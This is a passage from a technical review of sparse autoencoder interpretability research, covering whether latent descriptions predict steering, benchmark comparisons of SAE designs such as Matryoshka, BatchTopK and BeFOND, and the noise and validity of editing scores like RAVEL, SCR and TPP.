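
### Do better descriptions mean better control?

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether descriptions matched both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated the latent more on average. For the output test, they amplified the latent at four strengths on three open-ended prompts and did the same with two random latents. A judge given the description and the three resulting sets of text had to pick the set that matched, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

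They compared the usual descriptions, written from activating text, with two kinds written from outputs, one based on the tokens that the decoder direction points to and one based on the tokens whose scores change most when the experimenter amplifies the latent. For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with the usual descriptions, and 56.5% and 54.9% with the other two. The usual descriptions did better on the input side. Combining all three sources gave the best overall results.

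If the judge recognises the right set for a share $q$ of latents and guesses for the rest, its accuracy is $q + (1 - q)/3$. An accuracy of 49.2% gives a $q$ of about 24%, and 56.5% gives about 35%. So even with descriptions based on a latent's effects, the judge could not identify the steered text for most latents. Better descriptions would raise its accuracy, but many latents may have no effect that is easy to describe, at least on three short prompts.

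Some latents have one simple description for the text that activates them and another for the words they promote. For example, one latent is active on text about business competition and promotes words related to war, which makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who knew only the activating text would expect steering with this latent to produce business writing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the descriptions from activating text and from the decoder for 100 latents whose descriptions passed both tests. They judged the two to be similar for 41 latents and saw no clear relation for 13.

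In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They gave each SAE a description score from SAEBench and a steering score from AxBench. The rankings by these two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical rankings. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

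The association was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, and it disappeared among those with an L0 of 520 or more. These results are based on averages over 100 latents per SAE, so they don't show whether the best-described latents steer best within a single SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering with well-described latents.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its $k$ likeliest next tokens:

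$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{original}}$$

A large change in either direction counts in a latent's favour. Average steering scores rose from 0.133–0.171 to 0.289–0.399, depending on the language model. Selecting latents by output score gave 0.233–0.292. Several groups of latents were tested and the best one was kept for each SAE, so some of the advantage may come from choosing the group after testing.

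Their abstract says that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after this selection. But the figure behind that claim, −0.069, correlates description scores with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering scores of the selected latents. An SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain. The result therefore doesn't show that good descriptions stop mattering among effective latents.

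### What could cause the gap

A latent with an accurate description might fail to change the output as expected for several reasons, each of which predicts something different.

| Possible cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Later layers ignore the latent's direction | The output barely changes when the latent varies over its natural range, even after the experimenter also removes everything else along that direction |
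| Later layers use the latent for something the description omits | The output changes consistently across prompts, but not in the expected way |
| Other latents carry the same information | Ablating the latent alone does little, but ablating it with similar latents does far more than the sum of the separate effects |
| The edit is too weak | A stronger edit produces the expected change while the text stays fluent |
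| The edit creates an unnatural activation | The text breaks down before the concept appears, random directions of equal length do similar damage, and values taken from real text work better |

The output score only registers tokens that a latent's own direction points to, so near-zero scores in early layers don't show that later layers ignore those latents. A latent that makes the model write "school" after "primary" scores almost zero, although later layers clearly respond to it. The "primary" latent and the business latent are therefore better evidence that descriptions omit a latent's effects on later layers. To show that later layers ignore a latent, an experimenter would have to check for any change in the output, as Wang and colleagues did. They found that most latents changed the model's confidence very little. This is consistent with later layers ignoring many latents, but confidence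 can also stay about the same when the model swaps one likely word for another.

There is some evidence that several latents can have the same effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so the paper proposes adding these neighbours to the selection in case feature splitting has divided one concept among them. Redundancy explains a failed ablation, such as that of the biology latent in the unlearning experiment, more easily than it explains failed steering, because the remaining latents can preserve a concept but wouldn't obviously stop steering from adding one. The joint ablation in the table would test for redundancy more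 directly.

A latent's effect also depends on the steering strength. The "hair" latent had no visible effect at a low strength, worked at a higher one and produced only repetition above that. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction for every method. As the strength increased, the concept rating rose and then fell in earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in later ones. Testing a single strength can therefore make a usable latent look useless, which is why these studies try many. But tuning the strength did not make the "primary" latent work, and the SAE scores in AxBench were low even though Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept.

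### Detecting harmful intent, and the case for discovery

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The team expected a probe on a few SAE latents to work better on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have fewer ways to pick up misleading patterns.

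The ordinary probe had an area under the curve above 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs also lost some of the information, since a linear probe on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one on the original activations.

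This experiment shows that an SAE can have thousands of well-described latents but no single latent for the concept someone needs, which is a problem even before any editing. Smith and colleagues only read the latents and did not edit them, so the experiment doesn't show that the latents had no effect on the model. The researchers could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the concept is too loosely defined to match a few latents. This experiment and other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering led them to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority, although they kept SAEs as a tool.

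They did find SAEs useful for checking their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected this and similar differences before running the comparison, and the corrections also made the ordinary probe more reliable.

*Position* (2025) generalizes from such uses, arguing that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher knows the concept in advance, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, such as an unsuspected source of bias in a model's outputs. A latent doesn't need to steer the model for this, because a description of when it is active may be enough to suggest what to investigate. But SAEs may not be necessary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni,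 Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without an SAE gave similar results in identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

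## How the tests rank different sparse autoencoders

Researchers also use the editing tests to choose between ways of training an SAE. Most papers proposing a new design had mainly shown that it reconstructed activations better at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs to see whether such gains carry over to other tests, and concluded that they don't reliably carry over.

### What SAEBench compared

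The comparison covers ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, P-anneal and Gated SAEs. P-anneal SAEs start with the ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty and gradually make it closer to a count of active latents. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. The Matryoshka SAEs in the comparison use BatchTopK's rule to keep most latents inactive.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. They did this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Every SAE processed the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. Only the TopK variants can set L0 exactly. The other designs sometimes missed their targets, so a fair comparison needs scores across a range of L0 values.

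The baseline is PCA, with every component treated as a latent. PCA reconstructs activations perfectly, but nearly all its components are active at once, with an L0 of about 2,300 on Gemma-2-2B. Its scores show how well directions perform on a test without being trained to be sparse.

A design's rank can also depend on details of its training. In a first release in December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the ReLU training procedure, these SAEs showed the most. The researchers now think the earlier ReLU SAEs showed less absorption because many of their latents were never active.

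### Which designs came out ahead

Among the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on three of the four editing tests (RAVEL, SCR and TPP). Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30 to 40% on SCR. But at an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs.

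Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their advantage may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst and trailed every other design on RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The five remaining designs were often hard to tell apart, even though their inventors mainly wanted to improve reconstruction.

ReLU SAEs did about as well as the others on Unlearning. One likely reason is that the test does little to penalise an SAE that spreads a concept over many latents. Clamping the selected latents to negative values, unlike setting them to zero, can outweigh the effect of latents that the selection missed.

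The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work well, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma. Which signal they removed might also matter, since in 2024 they removed gender in Pythia-70M but profession in Gemma-2-2B. If Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B differ in the same way, their SCR scores partly reflect different tasks.

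Few results are available for other models. Wang and colleagues ran SAEBench on Qwen-2.5-3B. They found the best descriptions at low L0, as on Gemma, but describe SCR and RAVEL as more fragile in the highest-capacity SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, advises treating published comparisons of designs as references rather than established rules, since studies use different baselines, models and sparsity limits.

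### Why wider SAEs can score lower

A wider dictionary improved reconstruction and descriptions for every design. At a fixed number of ablated latents, it lowered the SCR score for most designs but generally raised it for Matryoshka SAEs. The public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, also get better reconstruction and descriptions with width, but worse SCR and TPP scores.

Karvonen and colleagues propose feature splitting as the explanation, because an edit limited to ten latents misses more of a concept when more latents share it. A Matryoshka SAE is partly protected against this. The innermost part of its dictionary has to reconstruct the activation with few latents, which favors general ones, even if the outer parts add many specific latents.

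They also consider a rival explanation, that ten latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They reject it because the scores of non-hierarchical designs still fell with width when they varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500. But this check compares the two widths at the same number of ablated latents each time. Holding the share constant would require ablating four times as many latents in an SAE four times as wide.

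Chanin reports scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that allow a rough version of that comparison. The last column uses linear interpolation between the reported scores to estimate how many latents the wider SAE needs to match the narrower one.

| Test and latents ablated | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Latents the wider SAE needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | About 28 |
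| TPP, 50 | 0.138 | 0.094 | About 85 |
| TPP, 100 | 0.220 | 0.157 | About 235 |

In each case, the wider SAE matches the narrower one with fewer than three times as many latents ablated. For this pair, ablating the same share of each dictionary, which means four times as many latents in the wider SAE, would therefore remove the wider SAE's whole disadvantage and give it the higher score. For example, ablating 40 latents in the wider SAE would give an SCR score of about 0.32.

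That result is consistent with feature splitting. The share of the dictionary matters only if the number of latents that carry gender grows with the dictionary, as splitting predicts. It would not matter if a wide SAE still had one latent for gender and used the extra capacity for unrelated concepts. The comparison does count against a more worrying possibility, that the wider SAE mixes gender and profession within its latents, because editing more latents could not fix that. So the lower score is a real drawback for someone who can inspect only ten or twenty latents, but it doesn't show that the wider SAE separates concepts less well.

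Neither explanation fits every result. A figure in the SAEBench paper shows that ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although they have no nested parts to protect them from splitting. Their scores remained the lowest, so they may have had more room to improve. Undertraining is another possible cause, since SAEBench trained wide and narrow SAEs on the same amount of text. It is less likely to explain the Gemma Scope results, because the 65,000-latent SAE was trained on eight billion tokens and the narrower one on four billion.

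A difference in L0 could also have affected the comparison. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists RAVEL scores for many Gemma Scope SAEs, labelled by width and L0. Chanin's RAVEL scores for the two SAEs, 0.697 and 0.706, are closest to those listed for L0 values of 82 and 72, which suggests these are the SAEs' labels. The labels are approximate, since Chanin measured an L0 of about 125 for the narrower SAE. But SCR scores are generally highest at moderate L0, so the small difference between 82 and 72 is unlikely to account for a 39% fall.

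### Why RAVEL and TPP favour a high L0

RAVEL scores depend much more on L0 than on width. The table shows scores that Vafaii and colleagues report for Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with each SAE's L0 in brackets.

| Width | Lowest L0 shown | | | | Highest L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.599 (22) | 0.664 (41) | 0.696 (82) | 0.721 (176) | 0.749 (445) |
| 65,000 | 0.647 (21) | 0.677 (38) | 0.704 (72) | 0.735 (141) | 0.749 (297) |
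| 262,000 | 0.636 (21) | 0.680 (36) | 0.704 (67) | 0.716 (121) | 0.752 (243) |
| 524,000 | 0.614 (22) | 0.680 (46) | 0.696 (65) | 0.725 (115) | 0.756 (227) |

Raising L0 from about 20 to the highest value adds between 0.10 and 0.15 to the score at every width. The four SAEs in the middle column, with L0 values between 65 and 82, differ by less than 0.01, although the widest has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest. Width helps somewhat at the highest L0 values, where the widest SAE scores slightly higher than the narrowest while using about half as many active latents.

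Among SAEBench's SAEs, those with L0 values above 400 scored best on RAVEL and TPP, but not on SCR. The usual L0 range is 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when an SAE can use only a few latents at a time, it has to combine several concepts in one latent, which makes them harder to edit separately. They did not test this hypothesis, and it does not explain the SCR result. If low-L0 latents mix concepts, SCR scores should also be lower at low L0, because the test ablates latents for one concept and a good score requires the other concept to survive.

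The three tests differ in ways that may account for the pattern. In RAVEL, the mask can select any number of latents, so a higher L0 gives it more latents to combine into an accurate change. At an L0 of 20, at most 40 latents can affect a given swap, compared with 890 at an L0 of 445. RAVEL also leaves out the reconstruction error term, so the better reconstruction that comes with a higher L0 could also raise the score. But reconstruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it also improves with width, and the middle column of the table shows no matching rise. Splitting could be cancelling the benefit there.

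TPP limits how many latents are ablated, but it gives higher scores for larger changes, and ablating a latent that is active on more texts can lower the target probe's accuracy on more of them. This would be consistent with the 2024 version's results, in which an untrained SAE with about 9,000 active latents scored fairly well. In SCR, removing more from the activation raises the score only if the probe then predicts the remaining concept better. Ablating broad latents that carry both gender and profession would remove useful evidence as well as misleading evidence.

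*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a re-analysis of SAEBench's results, also links RAVEL and TPP scores to a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and interpretable latents. It reports a correlation of −0.66 between completeness and monosemanticity, the degree to which a latent has a single meaning. Among SAEs with 4,000 latents, the correlation was −0.88. The paper concludes that a narrow SAE must give up accurate reconstruction to get interpretable latents, and that the missing information then limits its RAVEL and TPP scores. However, these correlations are calculated across SAEs with different L0s. A higher L0 tends to improve reconstruction while making latents harder to interpret, so differences in L0 could produce much of the correlation. The explanation is also indirect for TPP, because the test adds the reconstruction error back after the edit.

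No single L0 is best on every test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and recommend comparing new designs with baselines at several L0 values. Otherwise, a design could appear to separate concepts better on RAVEL or TPP just because it keeps more latents active.

### A new training method judged by RAVEL

In an October 2026 paper, Vafaii and colleagues use RAVEL to argue for a larger change than a new penalty or activation function. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. For each activation, it estimates the probability that each latent is present, revises those estimates over ten steps, and keeps the latents with a probability above 0.5.

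The revisions are meant to solve a problem with overlapping directions. Suppose two latents have the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the activation is $d_2$. It has a component of 0.8 along $d_1$, so an encoder that projected the activation onto $d_1$ would partly activate latent 1, although that feature is absent. BeFOND subtracts what other latents already account for. Once latent 2 is fully on, nothing remains for latent 1 to account for, and its probability falls. An ordinary encoder could avoid this mistake by reading latent 1 along a direction at right angles to $d_2$, but no direction in 2,304-dimensional space can be at right angles to several hundred thousand others. The paper proves that when two directions overlap without being parallel, no single fixed projection of the activation can give the exact probability that one of the features is present.

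BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature present in one activation in 10,000 has its direction updated only that often, so the direction improves slowly. BeFOND adjusts the size of the updates to compensate. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the dictionary then learns rare and common features at the same rate.

The BeFOND, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were trained on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives their RAVEL scores, with the best public Gemma Scope SAE of each width for comparison.

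| Width | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Best Gemma Scope SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.749 |
| 65,000 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.749 |
| 131,000 | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| 524,000 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.756 |

At the largest width, BeFOND scored 0.800 on Cause and 0.854 on Isolation, compared with 0.719 and 0.776 for BatchTopK, so it changed the target fact more often and disturbed other facts less. If SAEBench's skyline of 0.87 applies here, BeFOND's average of the two scores is 88% of the way from the floor of 0.5 to the skyline, and BatchTopK's is 67%.

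Matryoshka SAEs have no clear lead in this table, and at widths of 65,000 latents or more they score slightly below BatchTopK. SAEBench found an advantage for Matryoshka SAEs, but it often disappeared at L0 values above 200. Vafaii and colleagues used higher values than that. They chose each baseline's L0 based on its RAVEL score, which gave 400 for Matryoshka and 400 to 800 for BatchTopK. When both designs had a target L0 of 400 and 65,000 latents, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.737 for Matryoshka and 0.740 for BatchTopK.

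Whitening the activations before training doesn't seem to explain BeFOND's lead. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which stops an SAE from neglecting directions with little variation. All the SAEs trained for this comparison used whitened activations, yet BatchTopK scored about the same as the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained without whitening. The Gemma Scope SAEs also had a different design and far more training text, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of whitening.

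The paper emphasises that BeFOND used 160 times fewer tokens than the Gemma Scope SAE of the same width. But BatchTopK, trained on as few tokens as BeFOND, came within 0.01 of the Gemma Scope SAE's RAVEL score, so most of the reduction in tokens on this test did not depend on the new method. This fits SAEBench's finding that many scores are close to their final values after 50 million tokens. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens.

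L0 is harder to rule out as an influence. The paper's main results table gives target L0 values for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but none for BeFOND, so BeFOND might have had more active latents. That alone probably can't explain a gap of 0.07 to 0.08, since doubling BatchTopK's L0 from 400 to 800 at a width of 65,000 raised its score by only 0.005. The steady improvement with width is weaker evidence for the method, because Vafaii and colleagues also changed some of BeFOND's training settings between widths.

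BeFOND was evaluated on language-model activations with RAVEL and sparse probing. Because RAVEL sets no limit on the number of latents, BeFOND's higher score on that test doesn't show that it puts a concept into fewer of them. Sparse probing gives some evidence that it does. At the largest width, probes on a single latent were right 78.9% of the time with BeFOND and 77.4% with the Matryoshka SAE, a much smaller lead than on RAVEL.

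## How reliable the scores are

An editing score is useful for comparing SAEs only if it stays about the same when the test is rerun and tends to be higher for better SAEs. Chanin checked both in the 2026 audit that included the shuffled decoder. He was partly auditing his own work, since he co-wrote SAEBench and helped implement its feature absorption measure.

Chanin repeated each test on an unchanged SAE, compared scores with the known quality of SAEs on artificial data, and tracked scores during training. RAVEL could not be tested on artificial data because it needs a language model that knows facts about cities. The audit left out Unlearning, so there are no comparable figures for how noisy its scores are. Muhamed and colleagues had about 520 biology questions after filtering. As a rough guide, if the Unlearning score depends on that many questions, an accuracy of 0.6 has a standard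 error of about 0.02 from the choice of questions alone.

### Repeating a test on the same SAE

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, using a new random seed each time. Any spread in the scores therefore comes from the test. The last three columns show the smallest trustworthy gap between two SAEs' scores when each SAE has one, three or five runs.

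| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| RAVEL Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| RAVEL Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
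| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

RAVEL's main score varies little between runs. The TPP score with ten latents ablated is the least reliable, because a difference between two single runs must be larger than the score itself to be trustworthy.

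The thresholds come from a standard argument. If one run of a test has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Two equally good SAEs will therefore often differ by that much, and a trustworthy gap has to be larger than they would show in 95% of comparisons. Because $s$ is itself an estimate from only five runs, Chanin multiplies by 2.78, the cut-off from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

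$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Averaging $S$ runs of each SAE lowers the threshold:

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives about $2.3\,s$ for three runs each and $1.5\,s$ for five. The audit gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which omit the factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so anyone who uses them will trust differences that are too small. For two runs each, the formula gives $4.3\,s$, more than for one, because the noise is estimated from the new runs and four scores are too few to estimate it well.

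### Comparing two SAEs

Suppose someone runs each test once on the two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and gets exactly the averages that Chanin reports.

| Test | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Difference | Threshold, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.044 | 0.083 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

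The narrower SAE's lead on SCR is more than three times the threshold. Its lead on TPP is about half the threshold, so a single run of each SAE can't establish it. Three runs each would lower the threshold to 0.048, still slightly above the lead, but five would lower it to 0.031, which is below the lead. The published averages come from five runs, so this lead is probably real.

The wider SAE's lead on RAVEL is well above the threshold of 0.004 but only just above the threshold of about 0.009 that accounts for both SAEs' noise. The lower threshold uses only the wider SAE's noise, and the narrower SAE's standard deviation was 0.003, three times that of the wider one. Chanin treats the published thresholds as a rule of thumb and recommends recalculating them for the SAE in question.

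That advice matters most for TPP. Chanin's tables show that the noise varies among four SAEs, from three families of language model, by more than the factor of about two that he reports. With 50 latents ablated, TPP's standard deviation was 0.021 and 0.025 on the two Gemma SAEs, 0.006 on the GPT-2 small SAE and 0.003 on the Llama-3.1-8B SAE. The smallest trustworthy difference therefore ranges from about 0.01 to 0.10. SCR's noisiest result was on GPT-2 small with 500 latents ablated, where the score averaged 0.222 with a standard deviation of 0.060.

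### How RAVEL's two parts offset each other

Disentangle is the mean of Cause and Isolation, yet in the repeated runs each of the two varied almost twenty times as much as their mean. If they had varied independently, the standard deviation of the mean would have been

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.019^2 + 0.018^2} \approx 0.013,$$

but it was 0.001. That is possible only if Cause rises when Isolation falls, by nearly the same amount, which means a correlation close to −1. On the narrower SAE, the same calculation gives about −0.85. One run might have a Cause of 0.695 and an Isolation of 0.717, and another 0.657 and 0.755. Both average 0.706.

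The scores probably vary between random seeds because of the trained mask. A mask that selects a few more latents changes both the target fact and other facts more often. Training gives equal weight to changing the target fact and leaving other facts alone, so many masks are almost equally good, and the seed affects which one training reaches.

RAVEL's very low noise therefore applies only to the average of its Cause and Isolation scores. The Isolation score, which measures an edit's side effects, is much less precise in a single run. In a summary for practitioners, Chanin lists the two separate scores among those to avoid. Averaging each score over several runs would make them more usable.

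A rise in both Cause and Isolation is easier to trust than a rise in one, because the trade-off moves them in opposite directions. At the largest width, BeFOND, the training method that Vafaii and colleagues evaluated with RAVEL, beat BatchTopK by 0.081 on Cause and 0.078 on Isolation. Each gap is only slightly above the threshold for single runs, but a shift in the trade-off can't explain gains on both scores.

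### Artificial data with known features

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a program that returned an SAE's width would give the same answer every time without showing how good the SAE is. Chanin used artificial data, where the true features are known, to check whether better SAEs get higher scores.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. The directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between each feature's direction and its closest neighbour.

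To make one activation, the program first draws a random number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make some features common and others rare, with probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and slight correlations among the random numbers make some features tend to occur together. Next comes a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of any parent can be active at a time. This imitates concepts such as "dog" and "golden retriever". The program then gives each active feature a strength $c_i$ and adds everything up:

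$$x = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

About 34 features are active in a typical activation. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think real SAEs also have fewer latents than the language model has features.

Two measures compare a trained SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. It pairs each decoder direction $w_j$ with a different feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and then averages the similarities:

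$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

The F1 score measures how well each latent detects the feature its direction matches best. Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations and its latent is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. The latent is correct in 90 of the 120 cases where it is active (a precision of 0.75) and detects 90 of the feature's 100 occurrences (a recall of 0.90). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.82 here.

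An edit depends on the latent being active in the right places and writing the right direction. MCC alone can't show whether the same latent does both. Shuffling the decoder would sharply lower F1 but leave MCC unchanged, because MCC's pairing doesn't depend on which latent each direction belongs to.

### What happened to SCR and TPP

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs, each at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. He added a perfect SAE, whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features. Two features from different trees replaced profession and gender in SCR, and four features with the same parent replaced the professions in TPP. The table gives Spearman correlations between each test's ranking of the trained SAEs and their true ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With 35 SAEs, a correlation between about −0.34 and 0.34 could easily arise by chance.

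| Test | N | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

With ten latents ablated, better SAEs tended to get higher SCR scores. On a subset of 15 SAEs, the correlation between SAE quality and SCR score was still positive with 20 latents ablated, but it was −0.31 with 50 and strongly negative with 500, meaning that worse SAEs mostly scored higher.

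The size of the ablated set may explain the reversal, though Chanin doesn't test this. In this data, a very good SAE needs only one latent to represent the unwanted feature, or two where the task combines two features. Ablating 500 latents removes an eighth of the dictionary, probably including the latent for the feature that should remain. A poorer SAE spreads that feature over more latents, so some of it may survive.

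The same problem may explain why the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones at N = 10. After the one or two latents that matter have been ablated, ablating the other eight or nine can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The shortfall may be small, since the rank doesn't show its size and each run had only 9 to 12 pairs of features. But a test of whether an SAE separates two concepts should not penalise it for needing only one or two latents.

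SCR also depends on how the experimenter trains the biased probe. Chanin varied the training batch size on the artificial data and compared SCR with MCC across all 39 SAEs, including the perfect one and three deliberately broken ones. The correlation was 0.72 with batches of 8, 0.79 with SAEBench's default of 16, 0.70 with 32 and 0.54 with 64. These figures come from one seed, so only the drop at 64 is large enough to take seriously. That drop fits the earlier finding on Gemma-2-2B that probes trained with large batches barely learned to use gender.

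TPP's results are harder to interpret. At N = 10, its ranking of SAEs was unrelated to the quality of their directions (MCC), and SAEs whose latents were active at the right times (higher F1) scored worse. At N = 500, TPP had a respectable correlation with MCC but still a clearly negative one with F1. Differences in L0 could produce this pattern. As L0 rose, F1 fell for four of the five designs, while MCC levelled off or rose slightly. If TPP also rises with L0, as it does on real SAEs, it will correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1 whether or not it responds to quality. Chanin doesn't report the correlations at a fixed L0.

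Chanin also ran TPP on rarer features that the SAEs were not expected to have learned. On these features, a good test's scores should be unrelated to SAE quality, but TPP's correlation with MCC was higher than on the common features, at 0.42 for N = 10 and 0.75 for N = 100. This is weaker evidence against TPP than it seems, because sparse probing, which the audit recommends, failed the same check when Chanin changed the data so that features were active more often or varied more in strength, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67.

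The audit emphasizes that SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across those altered versions of the data. Each figure comes from only five SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so neither figure is strong evidence of how closely SCR tracks MCC.

### Scores that fall as training continues

For the third check, Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests on checkpoints along the way. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with one of each design at an L0 of 50 and the other at 100. The table shows how much the score changed per billion tokens for three of them, excluding the first 100 million tokens.

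| SAE | Test | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, L0 of 50 | TPP | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, L0 of 100 | TPP | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, L0 of 50 | TPP | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| BatchTopK, L0 of 50 | SCR | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| BatchTopK, L0 of 100 | SCR | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.060 |
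| Matryoshka, L0 of 50 | SCR | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

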